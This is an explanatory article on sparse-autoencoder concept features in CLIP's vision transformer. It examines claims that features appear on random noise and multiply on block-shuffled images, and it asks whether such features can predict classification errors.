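# Distorted images, concept features in vision transformers, and the prediction of model errors

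## Vision transformers, concept features and what counts as an error

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and updates those lists through a stack of layers. To learn what the lists represent, researchers often train a second, smaller network on them, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list as a sum of "concept features", each of which may respond to a particular thing, such as dogs, bookshelves or snow. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer pure random noise and found that recognisable features were still active. They also counted more active features when they cut photographs into blocks and shuffled them.

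Concept features are of practical interest because they might help predict errors. If a dog feature is active on an image with no dog in it, a user might be able to treat that activity as a warning that the model's answer is about to be wrong. This is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### One image through CLIP

Suresh and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/32 for their image experiments. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the CLIP design in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP trains two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, on pictures with their captions. Each encoder turns its input into a vector. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how well they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A batch of N picture-caption pairs has N² possible pairings,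 and training raises the similarity of the N true ones and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

The Mila group took its copy from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction that Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. (The size of the training set is a little unclear. Suresh and colleagues give 1.4 billion pairs from the public LAION collection, while Cherti and colleagues trained on subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion.)

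In the name ViT-B/32, "B" stands for the base size of the network and "32" for the width of a patch in pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer, gives the number of patches as the image's height times its width, divided by the area of a patch. A colour photograph 224 pixels on each side therefore has 224 × 224 / (32 × 32) = 49 patches. Each patch has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which a learned linear map reduces to a vector of 768 numbers called a token. The network adds a position vector to each token to record where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra token in front, the class token (often written CLS in papers), to summarise the whole image, which brings the total to 50 tokens.

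They then pass through 12 layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step (MSA below) lets every token draw on every other, and a small network (MLP) then works on each token separately. With LN for a step that rescales the numbers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues write a layer like this:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z_new = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

The "+ z" and "+ z′" terms matter most for what follows. Because of them, a layer computes a change and adds it to the token rather than replacing the token. The running total is called the residual stream, and researchers can copy it after any layer.

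After the last layer, the model maps the class token to a vector of 512 numbers. The text encoder produces a vector of the same length for each candidate label, from a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." The model predicts the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. With ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 candidates. There is no "none of these" option, so the model assigns a label even to an image of static.

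### What a sparse autoencoder does

The 768 numbers of a token are hard to read one by one, because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to express the same vector in a more legible vocabulary. If x is the token's vector in the residual stream, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here each dᵢ is a direction of length one in the 768-dimensional space, fᵢ(x) is a coefficient that is zero or positive, and b is a constant offset. Each direction is a concept feature, and together they form a dictionary. Suresh and colleagues gave their image SAEs 49,152 directions, 64 times the width of the token, and trained a separate SAE for each of the 12 layers. An encoder computes the coefficients from x in a single pass, and a decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the products to get x̂.

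Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the coefficients times a weight λ, which is high for a code with many large coefficients. Researchers usually want to keep L0 small instead, which is the number of coefficients that are not zero. A feature at 0.001 adds as much to L0 as a feature at 5. Minimising L0 directly is computationally intractable, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes L1 as the classical stand-in for it.

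A small example shows why the penalty has so much to decide. Suppose a token had two numbers instead of 768 and the dictionary had three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b at zero. For the activation x = (3, 4), all of the following codes are exact:

| Code | L0 | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 d₃ | 1 | 5 |
| 3 d₁ + 4 d₂ | 2 | 7 |
| 1.5 d₁ + 2 d₂ + 2.5 d₃ | 3 | 6 |

If d₁ is "fur", d₂ is "floppy ears" and d₃ is "dog", the same activation can be read as one, two or three concepts. Reconstruction error is zero for all three codes, so it doesn't distinguish them. Only the penalty favours the top row, and the first two codes differ in loss by just 2λ, which is negligible when λ is tiny. If the activation moves slightly, to (3.5, 4), no single direction fits it exactly, and the exact code with the lowest penalty is 5 d₃ + 0.5 d₁. L0 has doubled, but L0 alone doesn't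 show whether the picture contains more fur or the vector has just drifted off a direction that the dictionary happened to contain.

Two directions that are not parallel can reach any point in a plane, if the coefficients can take the necessary signs. In the same way, about 768 active features can reproduce nearly any 768-number vector, meaningful or not. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features nears the width of the model. The Mila group's image SAEs are already in that range, averaging roughly 760 to 1,140 active features.

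The L1 penalty also makes every active coefficient too low, whatever its correct value. Suppose one feature alone should explain an activation, with a true coefficient of 1. The loss for a coefficient f is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's coefficient is 0.9.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided this with the top-k SAE, which drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 in advance. A top-k SAE with k = 32 therefore assigns 32 features to every token, whether it comes from a sharp photograph or from static. Distortion can change which features are active, how strong they are, and how many different features appear across all the tokens of an image, but it cannot raise the count per token. Researchers who want to test for such a rise have to use an SAE with a penalty.

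### How a feature gets its name

Training yields 49,152 feature directions, which are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers run a large set of labelled images through the model and the SAE and look at the images that activate the feature most strongly. Suresh and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, averaged each feature's activation over the patches of an image and kept the 16 images with the highest averages. If all 16 show dogs, the feature is a "dog" feature. The team also computed a score for this agreement, called semantic purity, which is the average similarity between the text embeddings of the 16 labels.

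Sixteen images out of 50,000 is 0.03%, so the procedure describes a feature only at its strongest. It doesn't show what the other images with a coefficient above zero look like. Gao and colleagues give a language-model example of a description that seems right but is too broad. One feature fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every occurrence of "stop" still got a high score, because the scoring method gave it credit for the true cases and barely penalized it for the false ones.

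In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. They found a feature that fired on their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. Starting from the top images would also have been misleading, because someone who did so would have labelled the feature "lamp" and would not have expected it to fire on pictures of Brazil.

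The choice of images also limits the available feature names. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a feature for something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes has no fitting label.

A "dog" feature is a direction whose coefficient is highest on photographs of dogs. Saying that it is active on noise means only that this coefficient is above zero on an image of static. Further tests are needed to show whether the direction still represents dogs at that level and whether it affects the model's output. One such test adds the direction to the residual stream, or removes it, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

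### Kinds of distortion

Pure noise is the extreme case of a distorted image. Suresh and colleagues drew each of the 3 × 224 × 224 values of an image independently from a normal distribution, clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and rescaled the rest to the range of ordinary pixels. The result is coloured speckle around a middle grey. It has no correct label, so the model cannot misclassify it in the usual sense, and an experiment on noise alone cannot show whether features predict errors.

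Block shuffling keeps the pixels of a real photograph but destroys their arrangement. The Mila group used blocks of 112, 56 and 28 pixels, which divide a 224-pixel image into 4, 16 and 64 pieces. Smaller blocks create more disorder and more artificial edges. These edges cut through the model's 32-pixel patches because none of the block sizes is a multiple of 32. With 112-pixel blocks, a seam runs through 13 of the 49 patches, with 56-pixel blocks through 33, and with 28-pixel blocks through all of them. Shuffling therefore changes both the layout of the picture and the content of individual tokens. Blocks of 32 or 64 pixels would have left the inside of each patch unchanged.

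Common corruptions are milder and closer to what a camera might produce. The usual collection is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies blur, sensor noise, fog, snow, compression and similar damage to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The original labels remain correct because the damage doesn't change what object is in the photograph.

A sharp photograph of something the model has no label for is a different problem from a distorted image. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses separate test sets for the two cases. One group shows only things that ImageNet has labels for, but with a different appearance: pencil sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), new photographs (ImageNet-V2) and photographs selected because models find them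 hard (ImageNet-A). The other group contains material from outside ImageNet, some similar to it and some very different, such as pictures of textures. When the correct label is missing, every answer is wrong, so recognising that the object is unfamiliar is enough to predict the error. A blurred or shuffled photograph can still be labelled correctly, so detecting the distortion is not enough.

### A blurred dog with the right label

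Three claims about concept features are easy to confuse. The first is that the features fire on distorted input. The second is that their activity indicates whether the input is distorted, which is shift detection (often called out-of-distribution detection). The third is that their activity indicates whether the model's output is wrong, which is error prediction. The first claim can be true without the other two, because a feature that fires equally often on sharp and distorted photographs carries no information about distortion or errors.

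Shift detection and error prediction can differ on the same image. If a model still classifies a blurred photograph of a dog as "dog", a good shift detector should flag the image because it differs from ordinary photographs, but a good error predictor should not, because the classification is correct. If the model classifies a sharp photograph of a dog as "timber wolf", only the error predictor should flag it.

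To score either kind of detector, researchers commonly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance and 100% a perfect ranking. Suppose the score is the number of active features, and take four pictures with invented counts:

| Picture | Model's label | Active features |
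| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp dog | dog | 960 |
| Sharp dog | timber wolf | 962 |
| Blurred dog | mop | 990 |
| Blurred dog | dog | 1,000 |

For shift detection, the blurred pictures are the positives. Each scores above both sharp pictures, so all four comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 100%. For error prediction, the positives are the pictures misclassified as "timber wolf" (962) and "mop" (990). Each scores above the correctly classified sharp dog (960) but below the correctly classified blurred one (1,000). Only two of the four comparisons are correct, so the same scores give an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

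Measured accuracies show that real cases fall somewhere in between. Olson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of DINOv2 and got 83.2% of ordinary ImageNet validation images right, and 62.2% of the pencil sketches. On an equal mixture of the two sets, a perfect sketch detector used to predict errors would flag 69% of the errors and 43% of the correct answers, giving an AUROC of about 63% (with ties counted as half). A score in the low sixties on a mixture of clean and altered images may therefore reflect only the ability to tell the two apart. Ruling that out requires testing on images that all have the same degree of distortion. Models can also fail on undistorted images. With a ResNet, an older kind of image network, the same procedure got 80.1% of the ordinary images right, but only 5.0% of the undistorted but difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.

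For images, an error here is a misclassification, a label that differs from the known correct one. Whether CLIP makes an error depends partly on how the class names are worded. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone cannot distinguish them. Writing "A photo of a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. These changes corrected some errors without altering the image encoder or its concept features.

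Suresh and colleagues treat wrong image labels as a proxy for hallucination. The word usually refers to generated text that its input does not support, such as a summary that gives a completion date the article never mentioned. That summary is unfaithful to the article even if the date is true.

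## What appears when a vision transformer sees only noise

Researchers knew that image classifiers could give confident labels to meaningless pictures long before they looked for concept features in vision transformers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such pictures from random pixels. They altered some of the pixels at random and kept an altered image whenever AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave it a higher score for some class than any earlier image. For 45 of the 1,000 classes, this produced images resembling television static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence.

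AlexNet gave confident labels only to rare static, though, which the algorithm needed a long search to find. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across all classes was only 21.59%. A second version of the algorithm, which built images from regular patterns instead of separate pixels, reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 rounds. Many of those images contained features of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

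Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to what a classifier learns, which is p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. Such a model divides the whole space of possible images among its classes. The region for "lion" can be far larger than the part that lion photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling those photographs. A model that also learned p(X), the probability of the image itself, could discount labels for improbable images, but the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. When the team retrained a network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, the median confidence for newly bred images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of such retraining made no difference on a network for handwritten digits.

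In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked the pixels in real images that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5% were left, with their values unchanged. The networks still labelled these images confidently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, three convolutional networks classified 92% to 95% of the masked images correctly, while four people classified 19.2% correctly. When the team kept a random 5% of pixels instead, the networks' accuracy fell to chance.

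New networks trained only on the selected remnants did about as well on test remnants as ordinary networks do on whole pictures, so the leftover pixels carry information about the label even though people can't read it. Some of that information may come from the choice of pixels, since a trained network selected them. Carter and colleagues also found that the minimum number of pixels needed for a confident label was lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This is an early sign that the evidence behind a label can help predict errors.

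Later work extended these findings to newer kinds of model. Freiberger and Kun (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found single images, many of them unrecognisable, that CLIP matches strongly with many different captions. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) evaluated models that answer questions about pictures. When the picture was Gaussian noise, these models handled direct questions about objects but did much worse on contextual and counterfactual ones, with an average drop of 59% to 60%.

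Models can answer questions about an image even when there isn't one. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), the researchers asked several models which of four things was visible in an image, but supplied no image. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall and GPT-5 chose a person's arm, though the question had no "none of these" option. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses "mirage" for confident answers of this kind, which are often correct.

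### Training on 1.3 million images of static

Those experiments all concern a model's outputs. Suresh and colleagues studied a model's internal activations, using ordinary random noise without searching for images that fool the model. They generated 1.3 million noise images, to match the size of the ImageNet training set, and ran them through CLIP without changing its weights. They then trained one SAE per layer on the resulting activations, using no photographs. At 50 tokens per image, this gave each SAE up to 65 million vectors to train on.

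The team used photographs only afterwards, to name a random sample of the features. It named each feature in the usual way, from its top 16 among the 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and then ran two tests.

The first was semantic purity. Sixteen labels form 120 pairs, so with tᵢ for the text embedding of the i-th label, the score is

purity = (1/120) Σ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ), for i < j

The team counted a feature as interpretable if its purity was at least 0.75. Comparing labels by their text embeddings gives credit for near-synonyms. For example, the top photographs for an elephant feature in the last layer are labelled "tusker" and "Indian elephant", which would have counted as a disagreement if only identical labels matched.

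Steerability measures whether the feature's direction can change CLIP's answer. The team took neutral images on which the feature was inactive and replaced the residual stream x at the feature's layer with

x + α dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and α a strength that they found by trying a range of values (a grid search). They called a feature steerable only if the top label switched to the feature's own majority label on 32 out of 32 neutral images.

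Suresh and colleagues report that "a very large portion" of the noise-derived features passed the purity test. A smaller but "non-negligible" number also passed the steering test, particularly in the early and middle layers.

### From dishrags to elephants

The features become more recognisable with depth. Suresh and colleagues illustrate three for each layer from the third onwards:

| Layer | Photographs that activate the three features most |
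| --- | --- |
| 3 | whatever falls on the last patch of a row; dishrag-like textures; birds in front of water |
| 4 | vertical folds in fabric; mesh; grass |
| 5 | clouds and water; soft, clumped food; printed text |
| 6 | furry dogs; cheeseburgers; watermarks |
| 7 | upright dogs; mountain peaks; crowds |
| 8 | fingers holding something; dog ears; odometers |
| 9 | shiny or metallic surfaces; snow; bookshelves |
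| 10 | owls and birds of prey; high landscapes; daisy-like flowers |
| 11 | sharks; vaulted interiors; small and medium-sized furry dogs |
| 12 | jack-o'-lanterns; elephants; cat faces |

The early rows are not very surprising. Static is a fine, repetitive texture, so a feature for dishrag-like texture arguably fits it. A position feature also has something to respond to, because every token carries its position vector whatever the image shows. Suresh and colleagues say that the layer 4 features do not form coherent semantic concepts. From layer 6 onwards, the input no longer explains the features, because nothing in random pixels resembles a cheeseburger or an elephant.

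These 30 examples come from ten dictionaries of 49,152 features each, so they can't show what a typical feature looks like. The share of features that pass the purity test is a better guide, provided the test is hard to pass by accident.

### Learned from noise, named with photographs

In Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, a plain-language account of the study, the researchers compare the effect to a person seeing familiar shapes in clouds and give examples of concepts that the model "imagines" in pure noise. The experiment supports a weaker claim than the comparison, which suggests that CLIP internally represents some noise images as pictures of elephants.

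An SAE trained on noise must have features that are active on noise to reconstruct its training data. The interesting part of the result is therefore the features' names, which come entirely from photographs. Any direction in CLIP's residual stream ranks the 50,000 photographs, whether it comes from noise, other photographs or a random number generator. CLIP's training also gives similar vectors to pictures with similar captions, at least by the last layer. The top 16 photographs along an arbitrary direction might therefore have much in common, in which case the purity test would partly measure how well CLIP organises photographs.

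The experiment does establish that noise images differ from one another along directions that also sort photographs into recognisable groups. This is a real finding, because the activations for noise could have varied only along directions unrelated to photographs. But noise images can vary slightly along the elephant direction while staying far from the activations of elephant photographs. If elephant photographs had a coefficient of 2 on this feature and noise images had coefficients between 0 and 0.02 (invented numbers), the SAE could still use the feature to reconstruct the noise, and the feature would still get the name "elephant".

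Suresh and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the two sets of coefficients, which would be the obvious check. They also do not report whether CLIP labels the noise images with the highest elephant coefficients "elephant" more often than it does other noise images.

The paper also reports reconstruction scores for the SAEs trained on photographs but not for those trained on noise, so it is unclear how much of a photograph's activation the noise-trained SAEs capture. If they capture most of it, noise and photographs share a large set of directions, but if they capture little, the 16 top photographs are ranked by only a small part of what CLIP represents about them.

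Naming a feature after the photographs that activate it most can mislead even when an SAE is used on the kind of data it was trained on. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a larger CLIP model and traced each feature's activation back to the image patches that caused it. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. They checked 100 features per layer by hand and found that such mismatches were rare in the early layers but reached about 14% at layer 22. Attention mixes information across the whole image, so a feature can be active on one patch because of what is in another. The same tracing on a noise image could show whether a "dog ears" feature depends on a few chance arrangements of pixels or on the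 static as a whole.

### How hard is a purity of 0.75?

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.75 is high depends on how similar unrelated labels are. CLIP's training compares pictures with captions but never compares two captions, so nothing forces the vectors for "cheeseburger" and "odometer" to be at right angles. CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions of the shared space, a known "modality gap" that Freiberger and Kun link to the model's vulnerability to fooling images. If all the text vectors lie in one region, even unrelated labels may be fairly similar.

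The effect on the threshold is easy to work out in a simplified case. Let m of the 16 photographs share one label, and let every other pair of labels have the same background similarity s. The m photographs form m(m − 1)/2 identical pairs with a similarity of 1, and the remaining pairs contribute s each. A purity of 0.75 then requires the following:

| Background similarity s | Photographs that must share a label |
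| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 14 of 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 of 16 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 16 |
| 0.8 | none |

The test is strict in the top row, while every feature passes in the bottom row. Finding which row is closest to this copy of CLIP would require an average over the pairs of its 1,000 class labels. Suresh and colleagues report neither that average nor a purity score for random directions, so "a very large portion" is hard to interpret. Such baselines have mattered in language models, where *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs on untrained networks often score about as well as SAEs on trained ones.

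The make-up of ImageNet could also raise purity. About 130 of its 1,000 classes are dogs and cats, judging by the range of class numbers that Nguyen and colleagues give. A feature that responds to fur in general would pick up many dog breeds, whose names probably have similar text embeddings. Suresh and colleagues argue that their counts are too low because ImageNet has no labels for some features. Both effects are plausible, and they work in opposite directions.

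### What steering adds

Suresh and colleagues anticipated the objection that the features might be artefacts of the SAE. Their main answer is steerability, which addresses that particular objection well. A feature's name comes from the photographs that activate it most strongly, and the steering test then checks that name against CLIP's output on different images. With 1,000 possible labels, a direction unrelated to its name would rarely produce the matching label by chance.

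However, requiring the label to switch on all 32 images adds less evidence than it seems to. With a large enough α, the added direction outweighs whatever the tokens contained before, so the later layers get nearly the same input for all 32 images and their labels tend to switch together. The grid search also gives each feature several chances to pass. Random directions would again be a useful baseline. One could add each at the same strengths and count how often the label switches to the one expected from its top photographs.

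Steerable features are most common in the early and middle layers, which is also a little odd because the most recognisable features are in the late layers. One possible explanation is that an early direction for a woven texture, for example, can push CLIP's answer to "dishrag" by making everything look woven. Such a feature would pass the test without representing dishrags as objects.

Steering shows what a direction does when a researcher adds it to a neutral image at a chosen strength. In a noise image, the direction is only as strong as the noise happens to make it, which may be far too weak to affect anything. To test whether it has an effect, a researcher would have to remove the feature from the noise image's activations and check whether CLIP's label changes. Steerability therefore makes it likely that many of these directions carry meaning in CLIP, but it doesn't show whether they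 have any effect when the input is noise.

### Two dictionaries for the same noise

The other answer to the charge of artefact is that some of the features recur. Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of noise SAEs from different random starting points and compared a random sample of features from the two sets. Their measure was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts found in both sets by the number found in at least one. If the two sets are equally large, an index of J means that a share 2J/(1 + J) of each set recurs in the other:

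| Layers | Jaccard index | Share of each set that recurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 35% | 52% |
| 5 and 6 | 14% | 25% |
| Deeper layers | 25% | 40% |

Suresh and colleagues interpret this as three phases of processing. In the early layers, the residual stream still reflects the statistics of the raw input, which limits the range of concepts. A much wider range appears in the middle layers, and the set becomes more stable in the deep layers. They call the middle phase "conceptual wandering" and point out that overlap is lowest roughly where shuffled photographs cause the largest rise in the number of active features.

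But CLIP is the same fixed network in both runs and gives the same activations for the same noise image, so only the SAEs differ. Low overlap therefore mainly means that two SAEs can describe similar activations with different dictionaries, much as a single activation can have several exact codes. There may well be more such alternatives in the middle layers, which would be worth knowing, but it doesn't follow that the transformer is exploring anything.

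The comparison between layers has two other weaknesses. The team used different training settings for different layers, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and penalty weights from 0.000001 to 0.00001, which could affect how reproducible a dictionary is. They also don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, which need not be close to zero. If two features count as the same concept when they share an ImageNet label, two random sets of 300 labels out of 1,000 would have about 90 in common. That gives a Jaccard index of 18%, which is higher than the figure for layers 5 and 6.

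A more informative comparison would use two sets of SAEs, both trained on photographs but from different starting points. If their overlap also dropped at layers 5 and 6, the drop would be due to those layers or the training settings, not to noise.

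## What happens to the number of active concepts when images are shuffled

For their second image experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained the SAEs on photographs instead of noise, one per layer, using CLIP's activations for 1.3 million ordinary ImageNet images. They then cut photographs into square blocks of 112, 56 or 28 pixels, shuffled the blocks, and ran the results through CLIP and the same SAEs. L0, the average number of active features, rose most at layer 6:

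| Input | Pieces | L0 at layer 6 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact photographs | 1 | 966.4 | |
| 112-pixel blocks | 4 | 974.2 | 7.8 |
| 56-pixel blocks | 16 | 987.5 | 21.1 |
| 28-pixel blocks | 64 | 1,004.3 | 38.0 |

Suresh and colleagues write that L0 "increases dramatically" and conclude that the transformer uses more concepts as its input loses structure. L0 clearly rises at this layer, but by at most 3.9%, and it barely changes at most other layers. The table below compares intact photographs with the most finely shuffled ones and gives each SAE's training settings.

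| Layer | L0, intact | L0, 28-pixel blocks | Change | Learning rate | L1 weight λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 989.2 | 989.9 | +0.7 | 0.0006 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 757.8 | 757.8 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,007.9 | 1,007.9 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 935.1 | 941.4 | +6.4 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 965.2 | 973.1 | +7.9 | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 966.4 | 1,004.3 | +38.0 | 0.0003 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
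| 7 | 1,006.6 | 1,006.9 | +0.3 | 0.002 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 984.2 | 988.7 | +4.5 | 0.0007 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 9 | 965.1 | 965.8 | +0.6 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 854.9 | 855.2 | +0.3 | 0.01 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 1,142.0 | 1,145.6 | +3.6 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 829.1 | 829.6 | +0.5 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Layer 6 accounts for about 60% of the total rise. In seven of the twelve layers, the change is less than one feature, and the average over all layers is about half a percent. (At layer 11, the published mean and standard deviation for the two coarser shuffles are identical to those for intact photographs, to two decimal places. This may be a copying error.)

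A small rise in L0 can still reliably distinguish shuffled images from intact ones. At layer 6, the standard deviation of L0 is 1.0 for intact photographs and 2.0 for those in four pieces. If these figures measure variation between images, and the counts are roughly normally distributed, L0 separates the two groups with an AUROC above 99%. L0 would then be an excellent shift detector for this kind of damage, but it wouldn't show what the extra features represent.

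### A much larger effect in text

Suresh and colleagues ran the same experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model that also has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. They shuffled passages of text in sections of 30, 10, 6 or 2 words, or word by word:

| Input | L0 at layer 3 | L0 at layer 9 | L0 at layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact text | 13.3 | 67.6 | 31.6 |
| 30-word sections | 12.9 | 71.4 | 34.2 |
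| 10-word sections | 12.8 | 80.2 | 41.4 |
| 6-word sections | 12.7 | 91.5 | 49.6 |
| 2-word sections | 12.7 | 130.4 | 75.5 |
| Single words | 13.1 | 149.0 | 85.7 |

"Dramatically" is a fair description here, since shuffling single words more than doubles the number of active features at layer 9 and raises it by an even larger 171% at layer 11. The increase grows over neighbouring layers, from 3 extra features at layer 4 to 26 at layer 7 and 81 at layer 9, and then declines. In the image model, by contrast, the increase nearly disappears between layers 6 and 7 and partly returns at layer 8.

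The two results agree less closely than their joint presentation suggests. Suresh and colleagues place both peaks in the "middle layers", but the three largest rises in Pythia are at layers 9, 10 and 11 of 12. More disorder also doesn't always mean more features, since shuffling 30-word sections slightly lowers the count in each of the first five layers.

The text SAEs are also much sparser, averaging 11 to 68 active features per layer. They were all trained with the same learning rate, and those for layers 1 to 11 used the same penalty weight. The sparsity makes them less accurate. They capture 70% to 92% of the variance in Pythia's activations, while the image SAEs capture 99% of the variance in CLIP's. Still, their counts of active features are easier to interpret and to compare between layers.

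### What 966 active features can tell us

Suresh and colleagues define L0 as the average number of non-zero concepts "across the input sequence". This could mean the average per token or the number of different features in the whole input, but it is almost certainly the average per token. A Pythia passage that can be shuffled in 30-word sections must be longer than 30 words, and the 11 features reported at layer 12 seem too few to describe all of it. The image counts also match the values that the team reports as a standard training metric, which by convention is per token.

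A higher average number of active features per token doesn't imply a wider range of concepts per image. Suppose an intact photograph activates 5,000 different features across its tokens. After shuffling, each token could have 38 more active features while the total stayed at 5,000, if more tokens shared the same features. Suresh and colleagues describe an expanding "repertoire" of concepts, but they don't report the number of different features per image.

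The size of the count is a more serious problem. A token is a vector of 768 numbers, but the average token has more than 768 active features at every layer except the second. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of directions with non-negative coefficients in a 768-dimensional space can be rewritten using at most 768 of those directions, still with non-negative coefficients. The average token at layer 6 therefore has at least 198 more active features than its reconstruction requires, and at least 236 more after the finest shuffling. The sum can be rewritten this way without increasing the total of the coefficients, so an L1 penalty that worked as intended would favour the smaller set of features.

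At layer 6, the penalty weight λ is only 10⁻⁸, so training hardly discourages extra features. An extra feature with a coefficient of 1 adds 10⁻⁸ to the loss there, compared with 0.4 at layer 3. The weights at layers 3 and 11 differ by a factor of a billion, yet both layers have an L0 above 1,000, so the penalty doesn't control the number of active features in any simple way.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs trained on toy models and language models merge correlated features when L0 is too low, and reach degenerate solutions that also mix features when L0 is too high. They consider most commonly used SAEs too sparse, but the image SAEs here seem more likely to have too high an L0. If one feature mixes several concepts, or several features share one concept, 38 extra features need not be 38 extra concepts.

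The learning rates are another reason to doubt the peak at layer 6. The four largest rises are at layers 6, 5, 4 and 8, and the SAEs for those layers all had learning rates below 0.001. The only other SAE with a rate below 0.001 was at layer 1. Layer 7's SAE had a higher rate and shows almost no rise, although layer 7's tokens are layer 6's tokens plus what one more layer adds. It would be strange if shuffling strongly affected CLIP's processing at layers 6 and 8 but hardly affected it at layer 7. The training settings may well explain part of this pattern, and retraining every layer's SAE with the same settings would show how much.

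### How much of a photograph survives shuffling

Suresh and colleagues had expected a shuffled image to activate fewer concepts. They interpret the extra features as a sign that the model imposes meaning on its input, and suggest that the transformer responds to ambiguity by searching for structure that may not be there.

A shuffled photograph still has recognizable content, however. A 112-pixel block is a quarter of the picture and can contain a dog's whole head, and even a 28-pixel block shows fur or grass. If a "dog" feature is active on a shuffled photograph of a dog, the model is not imposing a concept that is absent from the image.

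Vision transformers are good at classifying shuffled images. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) reports that they kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did when ImageNet photographs were shuffled. A transformer without position information still classified intact photographs reasonably well and was less sensitive to shuffling than one with it. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer only on shuffled photographs. It then labelled 79.1% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, about 5 percentage points less than a normally trained model. On artistic renditions of the same classes it lost 17 points, so the information that survives shuffling seems useful but less reliable when the style of the image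 changes.

More recent work includes CLIP and compares it with people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, showed 800 photographs from 16 broad categories to 20 people, for a fifth of a second each, and gave the same images to a range of networks. The figures below are the share of each one's original accuracy that remained after shuffling:

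| Viewer | 9 pieces | 36 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation (DeiT) | 93.8% | 73.0% |
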